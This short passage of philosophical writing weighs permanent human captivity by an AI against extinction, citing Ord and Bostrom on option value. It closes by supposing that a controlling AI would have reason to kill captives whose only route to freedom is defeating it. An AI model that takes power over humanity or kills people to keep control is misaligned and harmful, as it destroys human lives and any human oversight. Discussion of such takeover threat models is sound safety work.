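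For those who care most about humanity's long-term prospects, permanent captivity is nearly as bad as extinction. Ord's *The precipice* counts both as existential catastrophes because both destroy most of what humanity could have become. But captivity might not be permanent. *Unpicking Extinction* describes Bostrom's argument that survival preserves option value, since people may later become wiser about what they want. A one in a billion chance of regaining the 20 billion galaxies within reach would be worth 20 galaxies on average. On this view, a slight chance of freedom could matter far more than the captives' living conditions. But if they could become free only by defeating the AI, that chance would give the AI a reason to kill them.
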